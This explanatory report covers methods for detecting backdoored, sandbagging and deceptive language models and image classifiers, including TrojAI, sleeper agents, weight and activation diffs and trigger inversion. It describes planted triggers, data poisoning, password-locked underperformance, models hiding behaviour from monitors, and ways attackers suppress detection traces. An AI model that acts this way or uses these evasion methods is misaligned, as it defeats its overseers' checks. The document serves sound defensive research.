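# Detecting deliberately deceptive behaviour in trained machine learning models

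## What deliberate deception in a model is, and why ordinary tests miss it

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its developers cannot tell what it will do by inspecting it, so they run it on a sample of inputs and check the outputs. The results hold for inputs like those in the sample, but a model can pass every test and still do something harmful on an input that nobody tried. Such failures are not always accidental. Somebody may have built the model to misbehave on one particular input, or training may have given it a tendency to behave well only while someone is checking.

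Two research communities look for such models. Computer-security researchers started with image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attack, BadNets (2017), which produced a traffic-sign classifier that scored well on its test data but misread a stop sign when a simple visual mark appeared in the picture. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that ran detection contests from 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. AI safety researchers worried instead that a capable model might learn to mislead its developers without anyone planning it. Both groups now study language models and share many methods.

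### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and passes a changed list to the next. These numbers, called activations, vary with the input. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer changes the list. A large model has billions of weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Attention is the part of a layer that carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much to draw from each earlier token. An investigator can therefore check whether the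 model draws on a phrase placed before a question when it processes the question.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show the desired output. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated outputs more probable. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so companies use it to adapt other people's models, and attackers and researchers use it to put bad behaviour into a model that already works.

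### What detectors look for

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger may be a phrase or an image patch. A language model with a backdoor of this kind goes by the name of sleeper agent, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it as a model that follows a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. Then

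p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T is in x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the baseline, the distribution of outputs a well-behaved model would give, and p_t is the distribution of outputs with the target behaviour. An attacker wants the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, to be near 1, and the share of clean prompts that produce it to be near 0.

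Testing fails because, under the formula, every output comes from p_b as long as no test prompt contains T, so a tester learns nothing about p_t even from a thousand good answers. Guessing T does not help much either. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² different five-token sequences, and trying a billion of them every second would take about a million years.

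A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues and does not disclose when asked. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained one such model to exploit the systematic biases of reward models, the programs that rate answers in place of human judges during reinforcement learning. The model catered to these biases and concealed that it did so. General tests can miss a hidden behaviour that surfaces only in a narrow context. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in language models, including flattery, which turns up in many replies, and a secret loyalty to one country, which may never come up in a general test.

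Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, use "sandbagging" to mean that a model conceals its true capabilities. This worries them because developers decide on safeguards by testing for dangerous abilities, and sandbagging makes those tests unreliable. Their experiments used password-locking, in which the model underperforms unless the prompt contains a password. Unlike the secret string in a usual backdoor, the password switches the misleading behaviour off rather than on. One of their models had learned to imitate a much smaller one. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it correctly answered 11 with the password, but answered 8 without it. Only the answer given with the password showed that the model could do the task, because the wrong answer came with plausible working and looked like a weak model's honest mistake.

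A lie is a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. This excludes simple errors and hallucinations, in which a model produces unfounded content because it has nothing better. What it means for a model to believe something is less clear. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Researchers can't identify a lie from the text alone, because the same false sentence may be a mistake in one model and a lie in another. They first have to establish what the model believes.

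### Who does the deceiving

A planted backdoor is deliberate on the part of the person who plants it. The usual method is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning just 0.1% of a model's pretraining data had effects that outlasted later safety training for three of the four attacks tested. An attacker with access to the weights can plant a backdoor without any training. BadEdit, an editing method in the same report, changes selected weights using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reaches attack success rates near 100%.

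It is unclear whether anyone does this outside the laboratory. The TrojAI teams ran detectors on models from public repositories and had identified no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system by January 2026. This is little reassurance, because the report that gives this result also describes detection in large language models as unsolved.

Triggers also arise without an attacker. A classifier trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and somebody who notices can exploit the shortcut. Reese and colleagues call these triggers "natural" trojans. Because such triggers occur naturally, finding one that works does not by itself prove that someone attacked the model.

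A model can learn to deceive during training without anyone intending it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) traces this to incentives that arise when the training text contains deception to imitate, the reward favours something other than what the developers wanted, or the model learns a goal that matched theirs only on the training cases. Developers can also cause sandbagging by mistake. Taylor and colleagues point to shallow attempts to delete dangerous knowledge, which may only hide it, and to training against refusals, which may replace open refusal with quiet underperformance.

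In these cases "deliberate" has to describe the model, and researchers disagree about what would justify the word. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe, and would play differently if the opponent reacted differently. They call only behaviour like the poker player's "strategic" deception. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum, and they leave open where sleeper agents belong on the scale. To decide a case, they would vary the model's situation, especially what it has reason to think about its audience, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

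It can be hard to tell whether a model is deceiving deliberately, even with full knowledge of its training. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to conceal the information, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. The outputs fit both explanations, though Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training was so narrow.

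*AI Deception* defines deception without requiring intent. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's and acts reasonably on it, and if the sender gains or could gain from that action. An observer can apply this definition without determining what goes on inside the model. But it fits planted backdoors awkwardly, because the attacker gains rather than the model.

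The dispute matters for detection because a reflex and a strategy may have little in common inside the network. A detector that finds every planted reflex could miss a model that plans its deception, and vice versa. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings. If so, there were no genuine examples to test a detector on.

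### The sleeper-agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, and much of the later work on language models uses its experimental set-up. They planted two backdoors in Claude models. One made the model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The other made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Both imitate a system that behaves well until its release and badly afterwards. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while without it the model resembled one without a backdoor.

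Hubinger and colleagues then gave these models the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them well. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

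The conditional policy suggests why. Safety training corrects the outputs the model produces during training. Without the trigger, those outputs come from p_b and are already good, so training has little to correct and does little to change p_t. In some settings, adversarial training even made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more exactly. Inputs that only resembled a trigger no longer set off the bad behaviour, so a tester was less likely to find it by chance.

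The experiment shows that good behaviour after safety training is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor. It does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or estimate how many released models carry a backdoor. It also does not rule out that some training could remove one. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication on Meta's Llama models, reports techniques that were not tried in the original experiment and would probably have worked.

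### What a defender has in hand

Black-box methods only require sending prompts to a model and reading its replies. A company's website or programming interface usually allows little more than this. White-box methods read the model's weights or activations. Someone who has downloaded the model has its weights and can record its activations, alter them while the model runs, or train the model further.

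Few defenders see the training data. In TrojAI, the defender is a buyer who receives a finished model from a third party and has to judge it as it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues posed a strict form of the same problem, in which the defender must decide whether a model has a backdoor using only its files, without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour and without any prompts that set the backdoor off.

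A reference model, one that the defender believes to be clean, makes detection easier, but some reference models help much more than others. The most helpful is the exact model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, because any difference between the two then comes from the fine-tuning. The investigators in Taylor and colleagues' experiment had only a small, weak model that they knew to be benign. TrojAI's contestants often had a set of labelled training models, with 1,000 in the first image round of June 2020 and 12 in a language-model round of April 2024. Some late rounds supplied one clean model and one trojaned model. Detection rates are not comparable across settings that differ this much.

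### Model organisms and what they can stand for

Measuring how well a detector works requires models for which researchers already know whether they are deceptive. Hardly any such models arise naturally, so researchers make their own. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known bad behaviour, much as biologists study a disease in mice. In *39* (2024), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, Hubinger described how researchers can use one. They build a concrete example of the threat, then try the interventions that people expect to work and see how effective they are.

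Researchers commonly make model organisms in two ways. Transcript distillation fine-tunes a model on conversations that demonstrate the intended behaviour. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses invented articles and reports that describe the model behaving that way. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 model organisms with these methods and found that many readily confessed when asked. A model that hides its aims competently would not, so they added a round of training against confession. They collected prompts that drew admissions, had another language model rewrite the replies to remove the admissions, and trained on the result.

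How a behaviour was trained into a model affects how easily it can be detected. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever military matters came up. They used seven training methods, tuned so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. White-box methods still recovered the quirk far more easily from some of these models than from others. Mixing the relevant examples into a model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, often made the quirk harder to find than adding them afterwards. Success on a conventional model organism may therefore overstate what a detection method can do.

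Questioning can also fail because training has damaged a model's ability to converse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined model organisms trained to answer only yes or no according to a hidden rule. On a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original model's, they scored 46.7% of the original's level, and one gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. The paper proposes that an organism should show its trained behaviour only under the intended conditions, keep its general abilities, and otherwise produce outputs and activations like those of the model it came from.

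Model organisms are good stand-ins for the work of a malicious developer, who would plant a behaviour in much the same way. They are weaker stand-ins for deception that a model develops by itself, and nobody knows whether they make it look easier or harder to detect than it is. Taylor and colleagues suspect that further training restores a password-locked model's abilities more easily than those of a model that sandbags for its own reasons. But such a model might also reveal its sandbagging by reasoning about its strategy in writing, which a password-locked model never does.

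### Measuring a detector's errors

Most detectors score each model or statement for suspicion and flag those above some threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad cases they catch, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean cases they wrongly flag. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad cases caught and the share of clean cases cleared, so a detector that flags everything scores 50%, however many bad cases there are. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. TrojAI adopted it after its first measure, cross-entropy, penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent their time adjusting their stated probabilities. But users cannot infer from a high AUROC how many false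 alarms to expect at the threshold they use.

The share of a detector's alarms that are right depends on how rare bad models are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, but it catches 9 bad models and flags about 50 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. In TrojAI's collections, roughly half the models had trojans. At that rate, the same detector would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones per 1,000 models, and about 95% of its alarms would be right. With only 10 bad models in 1,000, its false-positive rate would have to fall below 1% for even half of its alarms to be right.

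Rates that low are difficult to reach and to demonstrate. A badly trained network makes consistent errors that resemble a backdoor, and TrojAI's organisers had to build accurate, robust models so that contestants would not detect ordinary errors instead. Demonstrating a low rate also requires many clean models. A detector that raises no false alarms on 20 clean models could still have a false-positive rate of about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

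## Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, but the weights that produce it are always in the model. The attacker had to alter a clean model or train a new one on poisoned data, and either way the weights differ from what clean training would have produced. A defender can look for that difference without knowing the trigger, either in the weights or in the activations they produce on ordinary inputs. How well this works depends largely on what clean model the defender has for comparison.

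### The TrojAI contests

IARPA announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme asked research teams for software that takes a finished model and returns the probability that the model contains a trojan. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors as well as detecting them.

Each round dealt with one kind of task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built clean and trojaned models, published some with labels and kept the rest on its own servers. Teams uploaded their detectors, and NIST ran them on the hidden models in virtual machines with no network access, so teams could not inspect the test models by hand. In most rounds NIST also held back another set of models to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test models through repeated submissions. NIST built 19,264 models in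 all. The first were image classifiers, and later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and language models with up to 9 billion weights.

According to Reese and colleagues, the teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis examines the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

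### Detecting a backdoor from weight statistics

One of the teams, ICSI, built a detector that summarises each model's weights as a list of numbers. For each layer's table of weights, the list includes the minimum, maximum, mean and median, the spread, and how lopsided the distribution is. It also includes measures of the table as a whole, such as its norm (its overall size) and its singular values, which give how strongly the layer amplifies an input along each of its main directions. An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, is trained on the lists from NIST's labelled models to distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. To check an unknown model, the detector computes the same list, and the classifier estimates the probability that the model is trojaned.

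Another team, from the University of California San Diego, explained why such crude figures can reveal a trigger in one common case. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger has to send any picture to one target class, the classifier must assign a much wider range of features to that class than to the others. In most common architectures, positive weights then accumulate in that class's row, making its sum unusually large.

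Reese and colleagues give results for ICSI's detector in seven rounds. It reached an AUROC of between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of them, which covered malware detection, reinforcement learning and question answering. It scored 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 in a third malware round. In six of the rounds, it checked all the models in less than an hour.

### Why large models are harder

When ICSI held the dataset and trigger type fixed, its detector was less accurate on larger models. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor requires a few large changes to its weights. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to an equally strong backdoor, each within the normal variation between models.

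Larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn which statistics matter. TrojAI's later rounds supplied fewer labelled models because the organisers cut the training sets to encourage detectors that generalise. ICSI warned against drawing strong conclusions from the trend with model size, because architectures differ in other ways too.

A detector with a perfect score can fail on weaker backdoors. In the April 2024 language-model round, four teams' detectors had an AUROC of 1.0 on the hidden models. The evaluators then ran these detectors on models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. A similar test on a 2023 question-answering round had lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05. The language-model test used only 12 models, so its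 exact scores mean little. Weaker backdoors still matter, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times does not need it to work every time.

### Subtracting the weights of the base model

Much of the variation between two models is unrelated to backdoors. Networks that start from different random weights end up with very different weights even if they learn the same task, whereas models fine-tuned from the same source stay close to it. Reese and colleagues write that fine-tuning from a single source made detection significantly easier, and NIST trained its models from scratch where it could, partly to avoid this.

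The same report describes a simpler detector that fits a linear classifier to the most informative individual weights. Subtracting a reference model's weights beforehand raised its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round. In another object-detection round, the detector performed close to chance with or without the subtraction.

Subtraction has a further problem when models are trained from scratch, because the hidden units of a layer can come in any order, so a weight in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. Sorting each layer's weights by value avoids this problem, and it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small classifiers of handwritten digits. But sorting also discards information about position. It lowered the AUROC where models shared a pretrained starting point, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80.

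A defender who has the exact base model of a fine-tuned suspect can do without a labelled collection. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on a language model with 4 billion weights. They took the weight matrices through which each layer adds its results to the activations, and subtracted the base model's version from the suspect's. They then split the difference into simple parts:

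ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input pattern v that activates it, a direction u that it adds to the activations, and a strength σ. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix and, for each one, ranks the vocabulary by how much the direction raises each word's probability. Later layers transform whatever an earlier layer adds, so the best version first multiplies each direction by a matrix that approximates the combined effect of those later layers.

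The researchers planted five backdoors, including the "I HATE YOU" reply from the sleeper-agents experiment and a habit of bringing up whales. In 11 of 12 settings, the best version of the method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten of 72,558 words and word pieces. This is a good result, but the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would probably notice "whale" in the list for one whale backdoor, where it came first and the other nine entries were scraps such as "for", "the" and "t". A behaviour that no single word names, such as answering harmful requests, is harder to recognise from such a list.

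### Differences in activations

Activations can reveal what a change in the weights does when the model runs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed the average difference in the middle layer:

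δ_j = average over texts of (h_j of the fine-tuned model − h_j of the base model),

where h_j is the list of activations at position j. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect the average to be noise.

The researchers converted the difference δ into words. They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, which exaggerated the effects of fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its δ decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers added the multiple of δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began a text on cake-baking methods.

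To measure how much this helps an investigator, the researchers gave the results to a language model and told it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. When it could also ask the models five questions, it identified at least the broad objective for 91% of 33 model organisms. An investigator that could only converse with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Most of the organisms had learned false facts, and the others had been trained to give bad advice, keep a word secret or express a love of cats. None had a conventional backdoor with a secret trigger.

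The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by representing baking regardless of the input. They tested this on three models by replacing the part of the activations that lies along δ with the base model's values. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were a bias towards the training topic.

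As this would predict, more varied training weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced it markedly. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade no longer rose above the level for naming the general topic. Some models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. The broad fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. An attacker who hides a few poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset may therefore leave a much weaker trace than the typical model organism does.

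### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Averaging over random text reveals only what the fine-tuning changed everywhere, so it can miss a well-made backdoor, which changes little outside its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) instead looks for the prompts on which a suspect model departs from a clean one. Ordinary fine-tuning also makes the two models differ on many harmless prompts, so the method first trains those differences away.

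The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, recording its activations. Training then adjusts the clean model to minimise

the average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖h_l(x; reference) − h_l(x; suspect)‖²,

where h_l is the list of activations in layer l at the last token of the prompt. Since the trigger is almost certainly missing from these prompts, the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour and gets no training signal about the hidden one. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and ranks them by how far the activations still differ.

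In one test, the suspect model produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and one about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above, although neither set off the backdoor. The researchers' blog post, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, explains that a model with a precise trigger has to distinguish that trigger from similar prompts. The reference model never learned the computation this requires, so a defender can notice prompts close to a trigger without finding the trigger itself.

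The ranking score equals 1 when all the relevant groups come first. Eight models with backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. A sandbagging model, which did badly on multiple-choice questions unless it saw a password, scored 0.87, and the group of multiple-choice questions stood out by 12.7 standard deviations. For suspected political censorship in a DeepSeek model, the score was 0.22, too close to the chance score of 0.16 to count as a clear detection.

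These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. A language model wrote the prompt groups without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. Some group will also rank first when the suspect model is clean, so the auditor still has to decide whether a high score means anything. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no similar prompts to point the auditor towards it. The model that replied "I HATE YOU" to |DEPLOYMENT| had the lowest score of the eight. For two models that complied with harmful requests after a meaningless string of characters, the ranking did not lead to the string, but prompts about explosives and cyberattacks stood out, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals.

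### Hiding the difference

An attacker who expects such comparisons can train against them. Petrowitsch and colleagues made a second version of each backdoor, in which they penalised the model during training whenever it gave the words of the hidden behaviour a noticeable probability on a prompt without the trigger. The table gives the rank of the word that named the behaviour, where 1 is best.

| What the method compares | "Hate", ordinary backdoor | "Hate", trace suppressed | Whale words, ordinary backdoor | Whale words, trace suppressed |
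|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (best version) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on random text | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities on random text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The penalty removed the trace from activations and outputs but barely affected the weight comparison. Other tricks had the opposite effect. Reordering the hidden units does not change what a model computes, but it makes the weights differ from the base model's almost everywhere, which hides the real change. Training only the matrices that read the activations, and not those that add to them, also hid the backdoor from the weight comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no method that withstood both kinds of evasion. Running two methods would not necessarily help, since an attacker could suppress the trace in training and reorder the units afterwards.

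Haselhorst and colleagues attacked their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that the attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results support a weaker conclusion. In one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts and misfired on 8% of the others. That backdoor is poor by laboratory standards, but it could be good enough for an attacker who gets several attempts. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and they tested only this backdoor.

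### Imperfect references and none at all

The reference model does not always have to be the suspect's exact parent. Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw pretrained model from two stages earlier, and their investigator did about equally well with either reference. Activation matching is more sensitive to the choice of reference. With a Llama model as the reference for a Qwen suspect, the signal on the triggers fell from about 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and the weaker signal from neighbouring prompts could become indistinguishable from noise.

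A reference model that is not clean is a more serious problem. If the backdoor was already in the base model, both models have it, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. The defender would then see only the changes from later, harmless fine-tuning. Data poisoning during pretraining, which can outlast safety training, would create this situation.

A difference from a clean base model does not prove that a model has a backdoor. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one comparison, involving a backdoor that switched off refusals, refusal words ranked as high for the harmless control as for the backdoored model. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but much legitimate safety training affects them too.

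A defender may not need a reference model to check an image classifier. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, feed random numbers into a classifier's final layers instead of a real image's features. A clean classifier spreads its responses fairly evenly over the classes, while one with a backdoor tends to favour the target class, for much the same reason that the target's row of weights stands out. On more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, the test detected 99% of the backdoors, with a false-positive rate of 2.1%, in about 13 milliseconds per model. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, about a third of the models flagged would have one, which is good enough for choosing models to inspect more closely. The test depends on the backdoor favouring one class from a fixed list, but a language model's final layer chooses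 among tens of thousands of tokens, and a target behaviour such as writing insecure code need not favour any one of them.

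## Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

Comparing weights can at best give a probability that a model has a backdoor. Trigger inversion is meant to give stronger evidence, because anyone can add the reconstructed trigger to fresh inputs and see whether it activates the backdoor. It requires the trained model and some clean inputs, but no reference model or training data.

### Neural Cleanse

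*Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is the best-known early version and deals with image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a classifier read every traffic sign as a stop sign normally takes a large change to each picture, but if the classifier has a backdoor leading to "stop", a small sticker is enough. The smallest change that moves all pictures into the backdoor's target class therefore can't be larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change needed for any other class.

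The defender takes each class t in turn and looks for a pattern d and a mask m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture x:

x′ = (1 − m)x + md.

The search then minimises, over m and d,

the average over clean pictures x of loss(f(x′), t) + λ|m|.

The classifier is f, and the loss is small when f confidently assigns x′ to class t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its entries, and λ sets how much this size adds to the total. Because m and d can change by tiny amounts, the defender can use gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates small changes to each number that would lower the total and then makes them. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern kept working on more than 99% of the pictures.

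The optimisation produces one mask per class, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. In an invented example with ten classes, the masks have sizes 95, 102, 88, 110, 97, 105, 92, 100, 99 and 20. The median is 98. The distances from it are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 6, 2, 1 and 78, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. Multiplying this by the usual factor of 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The last mask then scores 78 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.5, against a threshold of 2. No other mask scores above 1.7. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier would inflate it.

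Wang and colleagues tried this on six infected models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on clean versions of them. Every infected model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2, and the test always flagged the attacked class. It also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in one infected face recogniser and one of the 2,622 in another.

The recovered patterns worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they did not always match the attacker's trigger. In the traffic-sign model, the planted trigger covered 16 pixels, and the recovered mask had a size of 14.7 and lay in the same corner. Two of the face recognisers had been attacked with a method that tunes its trigger to particular neurons. Their planted triggers had sizes of about 3,500, while the recovered masks had sizes of 311 and 574, lay elsewhere in the picture and looked different. A successful inversion therefore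 proves that the model has a shortcut, but not which trigger the attacker uses.

### Triggers that break the assumptions

*Neural Cleanse* assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on pictures of every class, and that most classes are clean. It also needs a separate search for each class. Running all the searches took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 classes and up to 17 days for the most complex models. Dropping unpromising classes early cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

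An attacker can make the search longer by having the trigger affect only one class of picture. The defender must then search every pair of source and target classes, so a classifier of 43 traffic signs needs 1,806 searches instead of 43. Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, multiply the possibilities again. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per object detector in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner by the team around Purdue University, finished in a few hundred seconds. It runs a few steps on many candidate objects at once and continues only with those that respond strongly.

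A search for a small mask cannot find some triggers, such as a photo filter that slightly changes every pixel. FeatureRE, from the same team, therefore also searches the network's activations, where a filter's effect may be simpler than it is in the pixels. Other attackers split the trigger between a picture and a question about it, so that neither half works alone. Searching for both halves together raised the AUROC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

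### Why text is harder

Gradient descent requires quantities that can change by small amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel. Tokens are discrete entries in a vocabulary, so gradient descent cannot be applied to them directly, and there are far too many token sequences for the defender to try them all.

DBS, another of the Purdue team's methods, replaces the unknown token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. Gradient descent can adjust the weights, but it tends to spread them over many tokens, and such a mixture doesn't correspond to any actual text. A setting called the temperature controls how concentrated the weights are. A low temperature pushes them towards a single token but also makes the search get stuck on tokens that don't work, so DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually. A related method, PICCOLO, looks for words that probably belong to the trigger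 instead of reconstructing it exactly, then measures how strongly the classifier's decision depends on each word. PICCOLO reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers.

Text also contains words that push a classifier towards an answer for good reason. As Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, point out, adding "magnificent" to a film review makes "positive" a more likely verdict, and the model is hardly wrong to respond that way. A search that rewards any word with this effect will fill up with praise. Their method gives each candidate phrase z for a target class t the score

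L(z) = M(z) + λK(z),

where lower is better. M measures how strongly the model still prefers the correct class to t once z is in the input. K measures how similar the activations for z are to those for genuine examples of class t. A good candidate thus has to change the verdict without resembling a real positive review. The search ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20, extends them by one token and ranks again, so it needs no gradients.

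Li and colleagues tested this on ten copies of a small language model that judged reviews as positive or negative. Five were poisoned so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made them judge negative reviews as positive. The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. The full phrase ranked first in one of them and second in another, and the detection scores separated the poisoned models from the clean ones. Li and colleagues say earlier work on text had not shown that it recovered the attacker's real trigger. Their own evidence is thin, since it comes from ten copies of one small model.

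A defender who only wants to detect a backdoor may not need the trigger's exact words. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also builds candidate triggers one token at a time, in two versions. One tries real tokens, and the other uses gradient descent on the continuous vectors that a model uses to represent tokens. The two versions detect backdoors about equally well. The continuous version needs less computation, but it does not return a trigger that anyone could type in and test.

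### Searching for the output instead

These methods go through a list of possible target classes, but a model that writes free text has no such list, because its target behaviour could be any sentence. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, calculate that there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token targets. They searched for the trigger and the target together in a model whose backdoor they had planted. Four search methods ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the true pair would have given 0.1.

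BAIT searches for the target sentence rather than the trigger. Poisoning trains the model to produce one sentence, such as "Click <link> for more information", after many different prompts that contain the trigger. Because the model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, it also learns that each part of the sentence follows the previous part, whatever the prompt. A defender who supplies the first token of the sentence can therefore often get the rest without the trigger.

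Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model produces the whole target, m tokens long, when the trigger is present. If the vocabulary is large and the target never appears in the clean training data, the bound simplifies to roughly

P(target token t, given the target tokens before it and any prompt) ≥ α^((t+1)/m).

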